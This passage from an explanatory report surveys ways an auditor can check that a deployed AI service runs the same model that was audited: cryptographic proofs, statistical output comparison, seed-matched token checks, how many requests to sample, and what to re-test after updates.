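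Another problem is that these systems usually prove a whole-number version of the model, while the service uses floating-point arithmetic. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the two can diverge on long texts or when tokens are nearly tied. An honest developer might then be unable to prove the answer it gave.

Song, an independent researcher, proposes committing to the weights in the format the service uses, recording internal values while the model runs, and proving that a random sample of the steps is correct within a rounding tolerance. By default, the guarantee allows just under half of the computation to be wrong, and is aimed at large changes such as replacing the whole model. Lowering this threshold to 10% would raise the number of samples in each group of steps from 105 to 691 and make proving take about 6.6 times as long. The main tests used models with 0.6 billion and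 4 billion weights, so the method has not yet been shown to work at frontier scale.

Developers can reduce the computation further by accepting weaker guarantees. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) generates proofs for only a sample of a model's layers and reports one run on Llama 2 70B. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) replaces a 388-second proof for Llama 2 7B with a few milliseconds of work. The second method works only if a sample of internal values can distinguish different models, and its proofs include some of the weights.

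### Comparing the service's outputs with the copy's

An auditor can also send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy and compare the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question about whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. Their test statistic is:

distance = A + B − 2C

A is the average similarity between two answers from the copy, B is the average similarity between two answers from the service, and C is the average similarity between one answer from each. The most effective version measured similarity by counting the positions where two answers have the same token.

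Suppose a prompt asks for a French city in one token. The copy answers "Paris" 90% of the time and "Lyon" 10%, while the service answers "Paris" 70% of the time and "Lyon" 30%. Two answers from the copy match with probability 0.82, two from the service with probability 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.66:

distance = 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08

If the two models were the same, the distance between them would differ from zero only by chance. The auditor estimates how large a distance chance could produce and reports a mismatch only if the measured distance is larger.

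With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected quantised and watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time across the changes tested, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each test cost less than $1.

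Those differences don't prove that a company replaced the model, because different software or settings can also change the answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the same test on resellers of commercial models, warns that passing it doesn't prove a match either.

Cai and colleagues got weaker results. For smaller models, the test usually failed to detect the substitution even when every answer came from an 8-bit version. For larger models, it did no better than chance when 20% of answers came from the 8-bit version. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style were right about 50% of the time on quantised versions, no better than guessing. Token probabilities were much more informative, but to use them the auditor needs the reference weights and a service that returns the probabilities.

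Newer text-only tests seem better at detecting a completely different model. One in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of such replacements but only 8% of slight temperature changes. Such a test would help a customer who suspects a cheap substitute, but an auditor often needs to detect smaller changes.

An auditor with a copy of the weights can do better. Engines usually choose a token by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total:

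chosen token = the i with the largest z_i + T g_i

Here z_i is the logit, T is the temperature and g_i is the noise, which is generated from a starting number called a seed. Karvonen and colleagues have the service and the auditor use the same seed, so both should choose the same token unless rounding changes the outcome of a near-tie.

For example, suppose two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.5, the noise values are 0.1 and 0.8, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so the auditor expects the second token. If the service returned the first, that token's score is the difference, 0.2, which could be due to rounding. A score of 5 would be very hard to explain by rounding. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

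In tests of Token-DiFR on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, over 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The method distinguished 4-bit weights from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens (AUROC above 0.999). Detecting a less precise cache usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The researchers measured performance at false-alarm rates of up to 1%.

Noise from different hardware hid the smallest changes in the 30-billion-parameter model, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. With matching hardware and software, the method detected these changes too.

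A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and can detect 4-bit weights from only about two tokens. But the developer has to record the activations, and the comparison covers only the model's calculations, not how the engine chose each token. Token-DiFR checks both and adds no work for the service. The auditor can process each finished answer in one pass, which is faster than generating it. If a developer won't share seeds, the auditor can send requests at temperature zero, where the noise has no effect.

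| Evidence | Models tested | Cost | Errors | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Llama 3 and 3.1, 8 billion weights | 3% to 15% less throughput on one H100 | None from chance; a flaw in the chip or software could invalidate it | Trust in the manufacturer, and software the auditor has inspected |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Up to about 400 billion weights | Roughly 10 to 1,000 times the work of running the model | Negligible chance of a false proof, if the cryptography is sound | A developer willing to build it into its systems |
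| Model Equality Testing | Mostly 7 to 70 billion weights | Under $1 per test | Misses about 23% of changes at a 5% false-alarm rate, and more in some later tests | Answers from a trusted copy |
| Token-DiFR | 8 to 30 billion weights | One pass of the copy over each answer | Very few for 4-bit weights after 300 tokens | The weights, and a shared seed or temperature zero |

Token-DiFR is probably the best place to start for an auditor who already holds a copy of the model, because it directly compares the service with the copy they tested. Song notes that ordinary customers of closed models don't have the weights, so they would need attestation or a proof.

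### How many requests to check

Suppose 10% of requests go to a model other than the audited one. If the auditor picks n requests at random and can tell for certain which model answered each, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.10)^n

With 29 requests, this is 1 − 0.9²⁹ = 0.953, or just over 95%. Smaller fractions need many more checks:

| Share of requests that go to another model | Checks for a 95% chance of catching one |
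|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If all 29 checks pass, the auditor would probably have noticed a share of 10% or more, but can't rule out a smaller one.

The calculation assumes that every request has an equal chance of selection. The auditor should therefore choose requests from a complete record after the service has answered them, and include every region, platform and type of customer. If the other model served only one region and the auditor sampled elsewhere, even 1,000 checks would not detect it.

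The share of affected requests can also change over time, as it did with Anthropic's routing error. Twenty-nine random checks would have had about a 21% chance of including an affected request at the initial rate of 0.8%, and over a 99% chance at the peak of 16%, so checks spread over several weeks are more useful than a single day of testing.

Each check also has to recognise the other model reliably. If it did so only half the time, the auditor would need 59 checks instead of 29. With a 1% false alarm rate per check, there is a 25% chance of at least one false alarm in 29 checks, so the auditor should investigate an alarm before reporting it.

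Model Equality Testing can't serve this purpose because it needs hundreds of answers to reach one verdict. A valid attestation or proof for an individual answer comes much closer. Token-DiFR might also come much closer for answers of several hundred tokens, but Karvonen and colleagues drew their 300 tokens at random from many answers, and tokens from a single answer may provide less evidence.

Sampling also reduces the time needed for proofs. At the published range of 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, proving 29 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 10 minutes to 7 hours. Proofs for a very large model could take longer.

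### When the model changes

A developer may update its service many times after an audit. CoSAI says producers must sign every new version, including those made by retraining, fine-tuning, distilling or quantising an earlier one. It also recommends linking each signature to the previous version's, which would let an auditor trace the current model back to the one they tested.

A new signature doesn't always require a new audit. A reasonable rule would be to update the declaration after any change to the files or settings, and to repeat the tests whose results the change could affect:

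| Change | What to add to the declaration | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New file layout, with the same numbers | New hashes and a conversion record | That the weights are still equal |
| New engine version or type of chip | The version or chip | Logits and token choices against the reference outputs |
| Quantisation | New hashes, the method and its settings | Important findings, on the new version |
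| Any further training | New hashes and a description of the training | Capabilities, safeguards and internal findings |
| New system prompt or chat template | The full text and the date | Behaviour in the product |
| New tools or harness | Their versions and descriptions | Capabilities that the tools could increase |
| New filters | The version and settings | Safeguards |

Further training deserves the most caution. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 1,000 examples of computer code, then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. After 42 training steps, their test detected a change in the model's continuations more than half the time. A developer therefore can't assume that training on one subject leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged, and someone has to test whether any change is harmless.

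A full audit after every small update would be slow and expensive. The contract could instead specify a short set of tests for each update and require a full audit if the results fall outside agreed limits. The auditor should compare each version with the one they audited, not just with the previous one. For example, if the limit is a rise of two percentage points in dangerous answers and each update adds one point, the third update would exceed the limit, but a comparison with the previous version would miss it.
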